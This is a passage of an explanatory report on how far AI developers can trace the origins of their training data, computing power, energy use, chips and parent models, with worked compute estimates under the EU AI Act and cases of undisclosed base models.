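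LAION urged everyone with a copy of the old dataset to delete or clean it. But deleting a dataset does not change models already trained on it, and nobody produced a list of those models. Thiel said "probably thousands" of models were based on one version of Stable Diffusion alone. Knowing Machines, a research project on training data, guessed that developers had trained "perhaps hundreds" of other commercial models on LAION-5B. It also counted 1,331 citations of the paper that introduced the dataset, but a citation does not prove that researchers used the dataset, and companies that used it may not have published anything.

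Citations are only a rough guide to who has used a dataset, as a later case shows. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes nearly 680 known or suspected images of child abuse and other harmful images of minors in NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images used to train software to detect nudity. One website had offered the collection for download since June 2019. The Centre found more than 250 academic works that had cited or used the dataset, or had used an image classifier trained on it. It reviewed 50 of them and found that 13 had used the dataset and 29 had relied on the classifier or model. Compiling even this partial list took a manual search, and the list omits anyone who used the dataset but hadn't published.

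One LAION-trained model, an older and lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion, remained easy to find on Hugging Face until Runway ML removed it in August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of unmaintained research models. The removal did not affect copies and modified versions that other people already had.

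If every provider had named its large public datasets, as the EU now requires, regulators would have had a partial list of the models trained on a given dataset within minutes. The list would have included the main commercial image generators but few of the thousands of modified versions, whose makers rarely count as providers.

Investigators could examine LAION-5B only because LAION had published it, as Human Rights Watch (2024) notes about its own research. Human Rights Watch reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset and found photographs of identifiable children. A developer with a similar private dataset would not have faced such an investigation, so the scandal is poor evidence that open datasets are worse than closed ones.

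### Data from vendors and subcontractors

Contracts and invoices should make bought data easier to trace than web pages, but they can still leave the origin of the text unrecorded. Suppose a developer orders 50,000 questions and answers about housing law. The vendor writes half of them and passes the rest to a subcontractor, which hires freelancers online. Each company knows whom it paid, but the payment records do not show whether a freelancer wrote an answer, copied it from a website or asked a chatbot.

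Cesarano and Monperrus explain that the properties of labelled data depend on who labelled it, which version of the instructions they followed and how the organisers settled disagreements.

Someone knew most of these facts at the time. A developer can ask for them in the contract before it pays, when the vendor has a reason to agree. Two years later the vendor may want a fee for searching its files, or may refuse to name a subcontractor that a competitor could hire. If the subcontractor has closed, its records may be gone.

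### AI-written text without a label

A developer that generates its own synthetic data can record the model, the date and the instructions it used. People who publish synthetic datasets often leave out some of these details. Longpre and colleagues found that the most common source of the synthetic text datasets in their audit was "ChatGPT, version unspecified", at 15.0%. OpenAI has run ChatGPT on a succession of models, so the name alone doesn't identify which model wrote the text. Synthetic text in the audited collections grew from under 0.1% of the volume of encyclopedia text in 2020 to 10% in 2024.

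AI-written text on the open web usually has no label. When someone pastes a chatbot's answer into a blog, only the words are copied. Some AI companies can add a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that their own software can detect. A developer collecting training data can check for a watermark only if the chatbot's maker added one and shares the means of detecting it, and even then rewriting the text can destroy the pattern.

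Other detectors use a page's style to estimate whether a chatbot wrote it. Suppose chatbots wrote 10% of a billion crawled pages, and a detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the human-written pages. It would flag 95 million AI-written pages and 45 million human-written ones. Almost a third of the flagged pages would be false alarms, and the developer couldn't tell which ones they were.

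The developer can still estimate the share of AI-written pages in the whole dataset. The detector flagged 14% of all pages, so if its error rates are accurate, the share is (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 10%. However, a detector's error rates depend on which models and which people wrote the text. If the true false-alarm rate were 8%, the same 14% would mean that AI wrote only about 7% of the pages. A developer could honestly report a range for the dataset but should not claim to know whether AI wrote any particular page.

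The date of collection is often better evidence of a page's origin than its style. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a page that a crawler copied in 2019 cannot contain its output. The date has to come from the crawler, since anyone can put an old date on a new page. A developer can rule out ChatGPT's text in the older part of its data only if it kept the crawl dates when it mixed datasets.

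A developer that knows which model wrote a text may still not know what that model was trained on. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that training on AI-written text adds a second layer of unknown sources. *The Common Pile v0.1* notes that people have released AI-written datasets under open licences even though the models that wrote them were trained on unlicensed text. The journalist's article on damp could influence a new model this way without appearing in its training data.

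### What a developer can still recover

Much depends on whether the developer kept the addresses, dates and original files.

| Fact about the data | Recoverable? | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Size, languages and types of content | Yes | A count of the developer's own files |
| Websites that supplied the text | Yes, if the addresses survive | A program that counts pages or words per domain |
| Whether an exact copy of a known file is present | Yes, if the original file or its hash survives | A comparison of hashes |
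| Licence of a public dataset | Often, at a price | A search of papers and repositories by hand |
| Author named on the original page | Often, at a price | The address, the date and an archived copy |
| Addresses of deleted duplicates | At a price | The original crawl and a second run of the software |
| Who wrote commissioned data | Sometimes, at a price | Help from the vendor and its subcontractors |
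| Author of an unsigned page | Usually lost | The author would have to come forward |
| Whether a chatbot wrote a particular recent page | Usually lost | A watermark, or an admission by whoever posted it |
| What an image at a dead address showed | Lost if no copy or hash survives | Nothing |

The effort needed to recover a dataset's origin varies greatly. Tracing a public dataset by hand is slow, but one team can do it for everyone. In the 2026 audit of chains, Jewitt and colleagues found that the top 10% of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which an unlicensed dataset led to a licensed model. Researchers who traced those datasets and published the results could save thousands of companies like Tern from repeating the search.

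Tracing individual web pages takes far more work. If finding an archived copy and reading the author's name took one minute per page, a million pages would take one person nearly nine working years, and a large web dataset contains billions of pages. Software could do most of this, but it would make mistakes, and it would not find the journalist's name if the only surviving address belonged to the advice site.

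## Records of computing power, chips and energy

A developer that has lost its records of where its training text came from can often still calculate how much computing power the training took, because this requires only a few totals, which the developer can usually get from more than one set of records. Someone investigating the origin of that computing power may also want to know where the machines were, who owned them, how the chips got there, or how much electricity the training used, but other companies hold most of those records.

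Suppose Tern rented eight chips from a small cloud company to train on its 40,000 letters. The cloud company bought its servers from a reseller and keeps them in a building that another firm owns.

| Question | Who holds the record |
|---|---|
| How much computing power did the training take? | Tern |
| Where did it run, and on whose machines? | The cloud company |
| Where did the chips come from? | The chip maker for the first sale, and each reseller for its own; perhaps no one for the whole route |
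| How much energy did it use? | The cloud company or the building's owner, if either metered those servers separately; otherwise no one |

The AI Act requires providers to document only some of this information, and for regulators rather than the public. The form in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) has entries for the number of operations, the days of use for each type of chip, and the energy used in training. It has no entry for the location or owner of the machines, or for the source of the chips. Companies that sign the code must keep old versions of their documentation until ten years after the model's release. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation unless their models fall into the Act's highest risk class.

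### Two ways to count the operations

The amount of computation used to train a model helps determine which legal rules apply to it. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is as capable as the most advanced models and could do harm across the EU. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, then test the model and reduce the risks.

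The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer two formulas. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

The formula is C = N × L × H × U, where C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is the peak number of operations each chip can perform per second, and U is the average share of that peak the chips reached. The guidelines apply it to a language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which each have a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, the result is roughly 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

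A developer can find the chip-hours in its logs or cloud bills, and the peak speed in the chip's specifications. Utilisation is the easiest input to lose, because someone has to measure it during training. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation in its example. It accepts any estimate that the provider judges to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure, so a provider that assumed 50% would stay inside the margin if the true utilisation was between 35% and 65%.

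The second formula starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model (mostly its weights), and D is the number of tokens it trained on. To predict a token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

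For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If the true figure were 30% higher, it would be about 8.2 × 10²⁴, still below the 10²⁵ threshold. The 30% margin starts to matter when the estimate reaches about 7.7 × 10²⁴, which for this model would take 18 trillion tokens of training data. Between 18 and 24 trillion tokens, the provider's estimate would be under the threshold but the true figure might be over it.

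Anyone who has the weights can count the parameters, however old the model is. The token count has to come from a record, and recording the size of the dataset is not enough, because developers often train on the same text several times. One model in the guidelines trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens in total. If its provider had recorded only the size of the dataset and not the number of passes, its estimate would have been 164 times too low.

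The Commission recommends the second formula only for some "dense" language models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For a model that has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, entering all 600 billion would give a figure 15 times too high.

The formulas for computing power use different records, so a developer that has lost its machine logs can use the token count, and one that has lost the token count can use its cloud bills. Almost nothing about the origin of training data can be worked out from alternative records in this way.

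### What providers may leave out

For the 10²⁵ threshold, the Commission wants providers to count all the computing that contributed to the model's capabilities, including computing used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. The guidelines list several kinds of work that providers need not count.

Providers may leave out the computing used to produce publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. A developer that cannot identify the chatbot-written web pages in its training data cannot count the operations used to write them.

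When a student model is distilled from a parent, its provider is also allowed to leave out the computing power used to train the parent. The exclusion helps developers that train a student on a competitor's outputs, because they have no access to the competitor's logs. But it also covers developers that own the parent and know exactly how much computing power it took, such as DeepSeek when it used R1's reasoning to fine-tune V3. This makes the reported total less informative. A student that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train may owe much of its ability to a parent that took 5 × 10²⁵, but its provider would report a figure well below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk if it notices it.

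The other exclusions mostly concern a developer's own work: safety tests, exploratory research, failed experiments, and the training of auxiliary models that score the main model's answers. The developer can know all these figures only if it labelled each job when it ran. Without labels, it could still use a year's whole cloud bill to estimate an upper limit. If that limit fell below 10²⁵ operations, the developer would not need the exact figures.

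The two formulas can also disagree because providers need not count repeated calculations. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later, which can add two operations to the usual six for each parameter and token. A log of everything the chips did may therefore give a total up to a third higher than 6PD, even if both records are correct.

Under one rule, a developer that combines the weights of existing models must include the computing used to train each one, which many companies can't find out. They can count a downloaded model's parameters, but the second formula also requires the number of training tokens, and they can't apply it if the model's maker never published that number.

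### Synthetic data from another company's model

A developer that buys private synthetic data must count the operations used to generate it, including those for any samples the maker threw away. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the developer needs to know the size of the generating model and the number of tokens it produced.

Suppose that 100 billion of the 15 trillion tokens in the earlier example are questions and answers from a vendor. The vendor generated them with a competitor's commercial model and kept one answer in ten, so the model generated a trillion tokens. Only the competitor knows how many parameters the model uses for each token. If it uses 20 billion, generating the tokens took 4 × 10²² FLOP, which barely changes the developer's total of 6.3 × 10²⁴. If it uses 2 trillion, generating them took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which raises the total to 1.03 × 10²⁵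 and puts the developer over the threshold.

The vendor's bills show how many tokens it paid for, but companies that sell access to their best models rarely publish the models' size. The guidelines make no exception for bought data. The European Commission repeats in its FAQ that non-public synthetic data counts, and exempts only the training of the model that produced it. By contrast, a company that modifies someone else's model gets a substitute threshold if it cannot find or estimate the original's training compute.

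The documentation form also makes the problem easy to overlook, because its box for synthetic data, like the corresponding section of the public summary, excludes ready-made datasets. A developer that bought one could correctly tick the box for private third-party data without asking whether a model had generated it.

The developer can usually manage without knowing the size of the vendor's model. The guidelines let it choose its own method, as long as it documents its assumptions and the uncertainty. It can ask the vendor how many tokens the model generated, assume a very large model, and check whether the total stays below the threshold. If the vendor had supplied only 10 billion tokens and discarded nothing, even a model using 2 trillion parameters would have added just 4 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.6% of the training run. The unknown size matters only to developers that are close to the threshold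 or use a lot of bought data. Those developers could notify the Commission as a precaution and argue that their model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

### Estimating unknown energy use

A company that rents chips by the hour may have no measurement of how much electricity they use. Annex XI of the AI Act (European Parliament and Council, 2024) requires providers to document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". Providers that do not know this figure may base it on the computing resources they used.

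The 70-billion-parameter model would need about 3.5 million chip-hours on H100s at 50% utilisation. An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, so the chips would use about 2,500 megawatt-hours. If the rest of the servers and the network add 40%, the total is about 3,500 megawatt-hours. Cooling and electrical losses might add another 10% in an efficient building or 60% in an inefficient one, so the whole run would use between 3,800 and 5,600 megawatt-hours. A provider that knew nothing about the building could report 4,700 megawatt-hours and be within about 20% of the actual figure.

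The Code of Practice lets a model provider write "N/A" for energy use if it cannot make an estimate because a compute or hardware provider has not supplied critical information. The model provider must then say what kind of information it lacks. The form offers no such option for training compute.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Member of the European Parliament, complained to the EU Ombudsman that this exemption violates the Act and makes the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Commission had replied that it could judge the code only as a whole. In February 2026 the Ombudswoman opened an inquiry. She asked the Commission to answer the complaint about energy and to explain why it could not assess individual parts of the code (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

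The wording of the Act supports Lagodinsky, since Annex XI gives providers a way to fill the gap and does not excuse them from filling it. Few providers should need the exemption anyway, because they are asked on the same form how many days each type of chip ran, which is the main input to the estimate above. The Commission says the AI Office will use such information to calculate a figure itself when a provider leaves the entry blank. Regulators would then have an estimate, but the provider would have little reason to press its cloud company for a measurement.

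Energy figures from different providers may not be comparable even when they are complete. The Act lets each company choose its method, so one may count only the energy used by its chips and another the energy used by the whole building. The Green Software Foundation, an industry body, points out that two reports of 1,000 kilowatt-hours may rest on different assumptions. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission has since consulted companies on a common method and asked whether they can get the data that method would need.

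The energy a model uses after release is harder to establish, because it depends on who runs the model, how often and on what machines. Nobody could add it up for a model that thousands of companies have downloaded. On the form, providers therefore report how many operations the model needs for a standard task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. For a dense model with 70 billion parameters, the figure is about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which the provider can calculate without contacting users.

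### Where the training ran

A developer that owns its data centre knows where it trained its model, but one that rents computing power usually chooses a region, such as northern Europe, and the cloud company decides which machines to use. The cloud company's scheduling logs show which machines ran the job, but the company may not keep those logs for long. The building's owner knows which company occupies it and how much power that company draws, but not what that company's customers are training.

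An investigator trying to learn who used the machines has to start from the cloud company's customer records. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models. Such an identity check records who opened the account. If the account holder rents the chips to someone else, the cloud company knows only the account holder, and whoever trained the model appears in the account holder's files.

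### Tracing chips after they are sold

AI disclosure laws barely cover where chips came from. The pressure to trace them comes from US export controls, which since September 2022 have restricted sales of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China. The chip maker knows its first buyer, often a company that builds servers, and each later seller knows its own customer. A seller evading the controls has good reason to falsify the paperwork.

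In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* described an "underground network" that moved Nvidia chips into China, partly through sellers in Singapore, according to Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025). According to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), an article by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, the US Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with illegally transferring servers and advanced AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China. The same article reports that the Commerce Department announced in June that it had closed a possible loophole for exports through third countries.

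A chip found in China may have been exported legally, so an investigator needs its export licence as well as its location to tell whether it was smuggled. Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* reports that the US government began to consider some exports case by case in early 2026, after President Trump had said that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200.

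The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to determine where advanced chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options in the draft: inspections of facilities, statements by companies, or a signal from each chip when it comes online. The act was one of three chip-security bills senators were considering in November for inclusion in the annual defence bill.

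The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster at least on the point that tracking is possible. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that newer cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips are. Nvidia's chief executive was due to face questions in Congress days later about chips that had reached China.

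The location-tracking software uses server readings and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Delay can be used to calculate a chip's maximum distance because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a request, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres round trip, so the responding device is within 1,000 kilometres. A slow reply reveals much less about location, since network congestion can also cause delay. The test must also establish that the reply came from the chip itself, not from another computer placed nearby.

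Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as a developer may use for one large training run. It will not recover the history of chips that changed hands before their owners installed it.

Foster also wants to require a licence to operate advanced chips, which would be verified before a chip could connect. Nvidia may resist this more strongly than location checks, because a chip that cannot work without a licence comes close to having a kill switch. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports that the company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and ...", because hackers could exploit them.

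Even a complete record of chip locations would not show which models the chips had trained. An investigator would need the developer's job logs to find which machines trained a model, the cloud company's inventory to find the serial numbers of their chips, and the chip maker's sales records to find the first buyer. If that buyer was not the cloud company, the investigator would also need the records of every reseller in between.

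## Tracing a model's ancestry through fine-tuning, merging and distillation

A model's lineage can be drawn as a graph in which each point is a model or dataset, and each arrow runs from something a developer used to what the developer made with it. Suppose Tern switches to Mix, a new model from Hugging Face. Its maker produced it by *merging*, which means combining the weights of existing models without further training. The simplest method is to average the weights, so where one parent has a weight of 0.20 and the other has 0.30, the merged model has 0.25. Averaging requires models with the same structure, so the parents usually descend from the same base model.

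Mix is a merger of two models, Legal and Chat, which different developers fine-tuned from an open model called Base. Legal was trained on court letters. Chat was trained on answers from a closed chatbot, so it is partly a product of distillation. The chatbot's owner keeps its weights and training data secret.

| Step | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Web text | Base |
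| Fine-tuning | Base, court letters | Legal |
| Generating text | Closed chatbot | Chatbot's answers |
| Distillation | Base, chatbot's answers | Chat |
| Merging | Legal, Chat | Mix |

Each item in the middle column starts one arrow, so this small graph has eight arrows. If each arrow independently had a 90% chance of being recorded, Tern would find all eight only 43% of the time.

Now suppose Chat's maker describes the chatbot's answers as "curated conversations" and does not name the chatbot. Only one arrow is missing, but without it Tern cannot trace the chatbot, its training data, any older models that its owner distilled, or any terms that restrict the use of its answers. Tern may not notice the gap, because a dataset with no recorded source looks the same as one that people wrote. Losing the arrow from Base to Chat would matter less, since Tern could still trace Base through Legal.

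Real graphs can be much larger. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the declared descendants of one of IBM's Granite 3.1 models and found 146 across five generations.

### Why tools for tracing software do not carry over

Software developers also build on other people's work, and they have tools for recording it. One of these, in-toto, produces an *attestation* for each step in building a program. An attestation is a signed statement that others can check, saying that someone carried out a given step on given inputs. SLSA, a security framework, adds levels of assurance to such records.

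Cesarano and Monperrus argued in April 2026 that these tools do not work for AI models. Anyone with a program's source files can, in principle, rebuild it and check whether the result matches the published copy. Nobody can check a trained model this way, because even repeating the training faithfully produces different weights.

They also argue that the tools assume one parent at each step, whereas merged and distilled models have several. This contrast seems overstated, because programs have many ancestors too. The 48 open-source projects they surveyed depend on 11,508 packages of code.

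A more important difference from software is that a model works equally well if nobody has named its parents. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) explains that software developers use package managers, which fetch the code a program needs from an explicit list. The developer has to write that list for the program to work, even if nobody cares about provenance.

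Cesarano and Monperrus think a model's lineage should include decisions as well as data and training steps. For example, a developer might train three versions of a model and release the most capable one that passes a safety test. If the developer lowered the pass mark, it might release a different version, even though the data and training had not changed.

Names also cause confusion. People often run a *quantised* copy of a model, with weights rounded to fewer digits to save memory. Users often call the copy by the original's name, even though it can behave differently.

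A model's ancestry usually spans several companies, and each has reasons to keep its part secret. Naming a dataset may reveal a trade secret or invite a lawsuit. A company that wanted to hide a parent model would leave its entry blank even if engineers designed a better format for recording lineage.

### How many models name a parent

Hugging Face has an optional field where uploaders can name a model's parent, but nobody verifies what they enter (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026, *TensorDex*) examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026 and found usable information about parents in 25.8% of them.

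Popular models are better documented, but Lan and colleagues still found the information missing for 54.3% of the most downloaded fifth of models, compared with more than 88% of those in the bottom two fifths.

Some of these blanks are correct, since a model trained from scratch has no parent. But Lan and colleagues classify 99.6% of models as fine-tuned versions of others. Even if that estimate is too high, models trained from scratch can account for only a small part of the blanks.

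An uploader who leaves the parent field blank may have named the parent elsewhere. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a simple program that searches a model's written description for the names of other models. The program found the correct parent for 54.3% of 2,055 derived models. The researchers could test it only on models whose parents they already knew, and it would probably do worse on models with poorer records.

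Software sometimes records a model's ancestry even when the uploader does not. Most language models come with a configuration file, which a computer needs to load the weights. Ajibode and colleagues reproduce the file for a model called rockchatbot, and one line contains the name of Microsoft's DialoGPT-small, apparently rockchatbot's parent.

Wrong entries seem to be much rarer than missing ones. *Spanner* (2026) compared the weights of 101 models with those of their declared parents and found two mismatches. It does not claim that either label is certainly wrong, and it predicts that a larger search would find more mismatches. It also found eight models that declared Qwen3-1.7B as their parent, although their weights were about a hundred times closer to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the version its developer had not yet refined. Those eight labels give the right model family but imply a stage of training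 that the models probably never had.

Such errors can spread because few people check. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) surveyed people who publish models on Hugging Face and people who use them in software. 40.0% of publishers and 45.3% of users said that undocumented base models made lineage hard to trace. To verify a model's parent, both groups relied mainly on the model's description and its maker's reputation rather than technical inspection.

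Documentation also gets less detailed with each generation. Laufer and colleagues found that a child model's description is on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derived models have descriptions containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

### How licences change from parent to child

Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 links between parent and child models and found that the child's licence differed from the parent's in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000. Some of these changes are lawful, since a permissive licence lets people release modified versions under other terms. But the changes tended to be from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence restricts some uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include a copy of the agreement. When a child of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most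 often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains those restrictions.

In their 2025 study of licences, Jewitt and colleagues found that only 0.4% of application repositories kept the obligations of the specialised machine-learning licences on their models. Some developers may have meant their own licence to cover only their code. The model's terms would then still apply, but a user who read only the application's licence would not know about them.

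A licence notice also records lineage, because it names whoever made the earlier work. In their audit of permissive licences, Jewitt and colleagues found that when a model came with a full licence text and notice, only 5.75% of the applications using it kept the notice. An application that drops the notice may lose its only mention of the model's maker.

More than half of the 317,133 language models that Ajibode and colleagues studied had no stated licence, and a similar share lacked a record of how the developer had derived the model from its parent. The researchers trained a program to predict the missing entries from configuration files and tags. The share of incompatible licence patterns they found along lines of descent rose from 34.8% to 36.8% after they filled the gaps. A pattern was incompatible if, for example, a model licensed for commercial use descended from one licensed only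 for non-commercial use.

This suggests that unlabelled models are not much worse than labelled ones. But the program learned from labelled models, so its predictions would tend to follow the same patterns. A predicted licence is also only an estimate of what the uploader would have written, so it gives nobody permission to use the model.

### Products whose makers did not name the base model

Companies sometimes know a model's parent and don't disclose it. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool, launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reports that within hours a user intercepted the tool's internet traffic and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5". The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot's staff with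 the discovery.

Cursor quickly confirmed the connection, and one of its founders called the omission a mistake. The company had known which model it was using, since its staff chose Kimi K2.5 as the base after running internal tests, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Moonshot said Cursor had access to the model through an "authorized commercial partnership". When Cursor launched Composer 2.5 two months later, it named Kimi K2.5 in the announcement.

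The evidence is weaker in the case of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. On 17 March, Rakuten (2026) announced Rakuten AI 3.0, a model it said it had developed by "leveraging the best from the open source community". kocpc, a Taiwanese technology site, reports that in less than a day developers found the name of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, in the configuration file, along with matching dimensions. The file shows that Rakuten used DeepSeek's design, but not whether it started from DeepSeek's weights or trained its own. If it did start from DeepSeek's, its engineers must have known, because they would have had to obtain the weights.

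If a company denies that its model was derived from another, outsiders may be unable to determine whether it was. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared weights and concluded that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied this, and Bin Adil and Aamir report that no neutral party was able to rerun the analysis during the dispute.

### The EU's one-third rule

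In the EU, a company that builds on another's model may have to name the original model, depending on how much it changes it. The European Commission considers the company a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the company generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

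Cursor appears to have exceeded this threshold. One of its executives said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training. Cursor's share would then be about three times the compute used to train the original, or nine times the threshold. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model and Cursor offers it in the EU, the company must publish a training summary on the Commission's form and name the model it modified. A company that made smaller changes and renamed the result might never have to disclose the original model.

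To apply the one-third test, a modifier needs to know the original model's training compute. If it cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for an original model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

| Original model | Threshold if its compute is known | Threshold if it is unknown |
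|---|---|---|
| 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, no systemic risk | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, systemic risk | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but designated as a systemic risk | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

A company that trains the first of these models further on 100 H100 chips for 23 days, at 50% utilisation, uses about 10²³ FLOP, less than 2% of the original's training compute. If the company knows the original's training compute, its own use is far below the threshold and it owes no summary. If it does not know that figure, the substitute threshold applies, and the company becomes a provider because it has used three times that amount. Finding the figure would raise its threshold 63-fold, so modifiers have a good reason to look for it.

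But the original model's maker does not have to publish the figure and may refuse to share it, so a modifier may take on legal duties because it cannot get the figure.

The modifier does not always need the exact figure. If the original is a dense language model with 70 billion parameters, and its public summary puts its training text at more than 10 trillion tokens, the formula based on parameters and tokens gives at least 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A third of that is 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the company that used 10²³ FLOP could show that it was below the threshold. The Commission has not said whether it would accept a minimum in place of an estimate.

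The last row of the table is an exception, where not knowing the original model's training compute delays the duty. The Commission can designate a model as posing a systemic risk even if its training took less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the substitute threshold may then be higher than a third of the compute actually used. The same can happen with a model that took less than 10²³ FLOP but that the Commission exceptionally regards as general-purpose.

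Tern's fine-tuning uses too little compute to reach either threshold. If its model has 7 billion parameters and its 40,000 letters average 500 tokens each, training on them three times takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 1/13,000 of the lower threshold.

Merging does not fit the rule well. Averaging two models with 70 billion parameters each takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, which is negligible compared with training either one. By that measure, a company that merges models would never become a provider, even if the result were much more capable than its parents. The parents' training counts towards the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk, but the guidelines do not make clear whether it also counts as part of the modification.

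The Commission says few modifications currently meet the one-third criterion, but it expects more to do so as companies use more computing power. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

### What a modifier does not have to document

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, in both its technical documentation and its training summary. This limit is fair because the modifier may have no way to learn how the original model's maker collected its data. But making the modifier a provider therefore does not fill any gaps in the original model's records.

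The original model may be an older one whose summary is not due until August 2027, or an open-source one whose maker is exempt from technical documentation. A regulator could therefore have a complete technical file on a modification but none on the original model.

A company can also become responsible for a whole model without modifying it. If the model's original maker has clearly ruled out its use in the EU and another company builds it into a product there, the Commission regards the second company as the model's provider. That company would then have to answer for training it did not carry out, relying on the original maker for help.

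Companies that modify a model but stay below the threshold owe no documentation as model providers. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, advises them to record why they fall below it, but they do not have to publish that record. This leaves a gap when several companies modify a model in turn. Suppose five companies each train it further, using 20% as much compute as the original training. None of them passes the one-third threshold, so none has to summarise its training data, yet together they account for half the compute behind the final model.

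## Telling missing information from withheld information

Cursor knew that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5 but didn't name that model at launch. Other companies may also be withholding facts about their data and computing power. A developer that doesn't want to answer can say that nobody kept the record, and outsiders can rarely prove otherwise. If most gaps in AI disclosures come from withholding, missing records are a minor problem and regulators only need to press harder for answers.

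Much of the evidence supports that suspicion, but the support is considerably stronger for computing power and crawled websites than for text whose author nobody recorded.

### What competitors have managed to disclose

An outsider who doubts a company's excuse can check whether a similar company has published the same fact. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, giving a developer one point for each fact it adequately disclosed. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14.

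The 17-point drop exaggerates the decline in companies' disclosure, because the researchers had rewritten the index. They kept only nine indicators unchanged, introduced 55 new ones and made several others stricter. But companies also cooperated less. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency did not suit a business that sells to other businesses. Wan and colleagues do not report any company giving a lack of records as a reason.

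Twenty-six of the indicators concern the origin and make-up of the training data or the computing power. The table shows the points eight of the companies earned.

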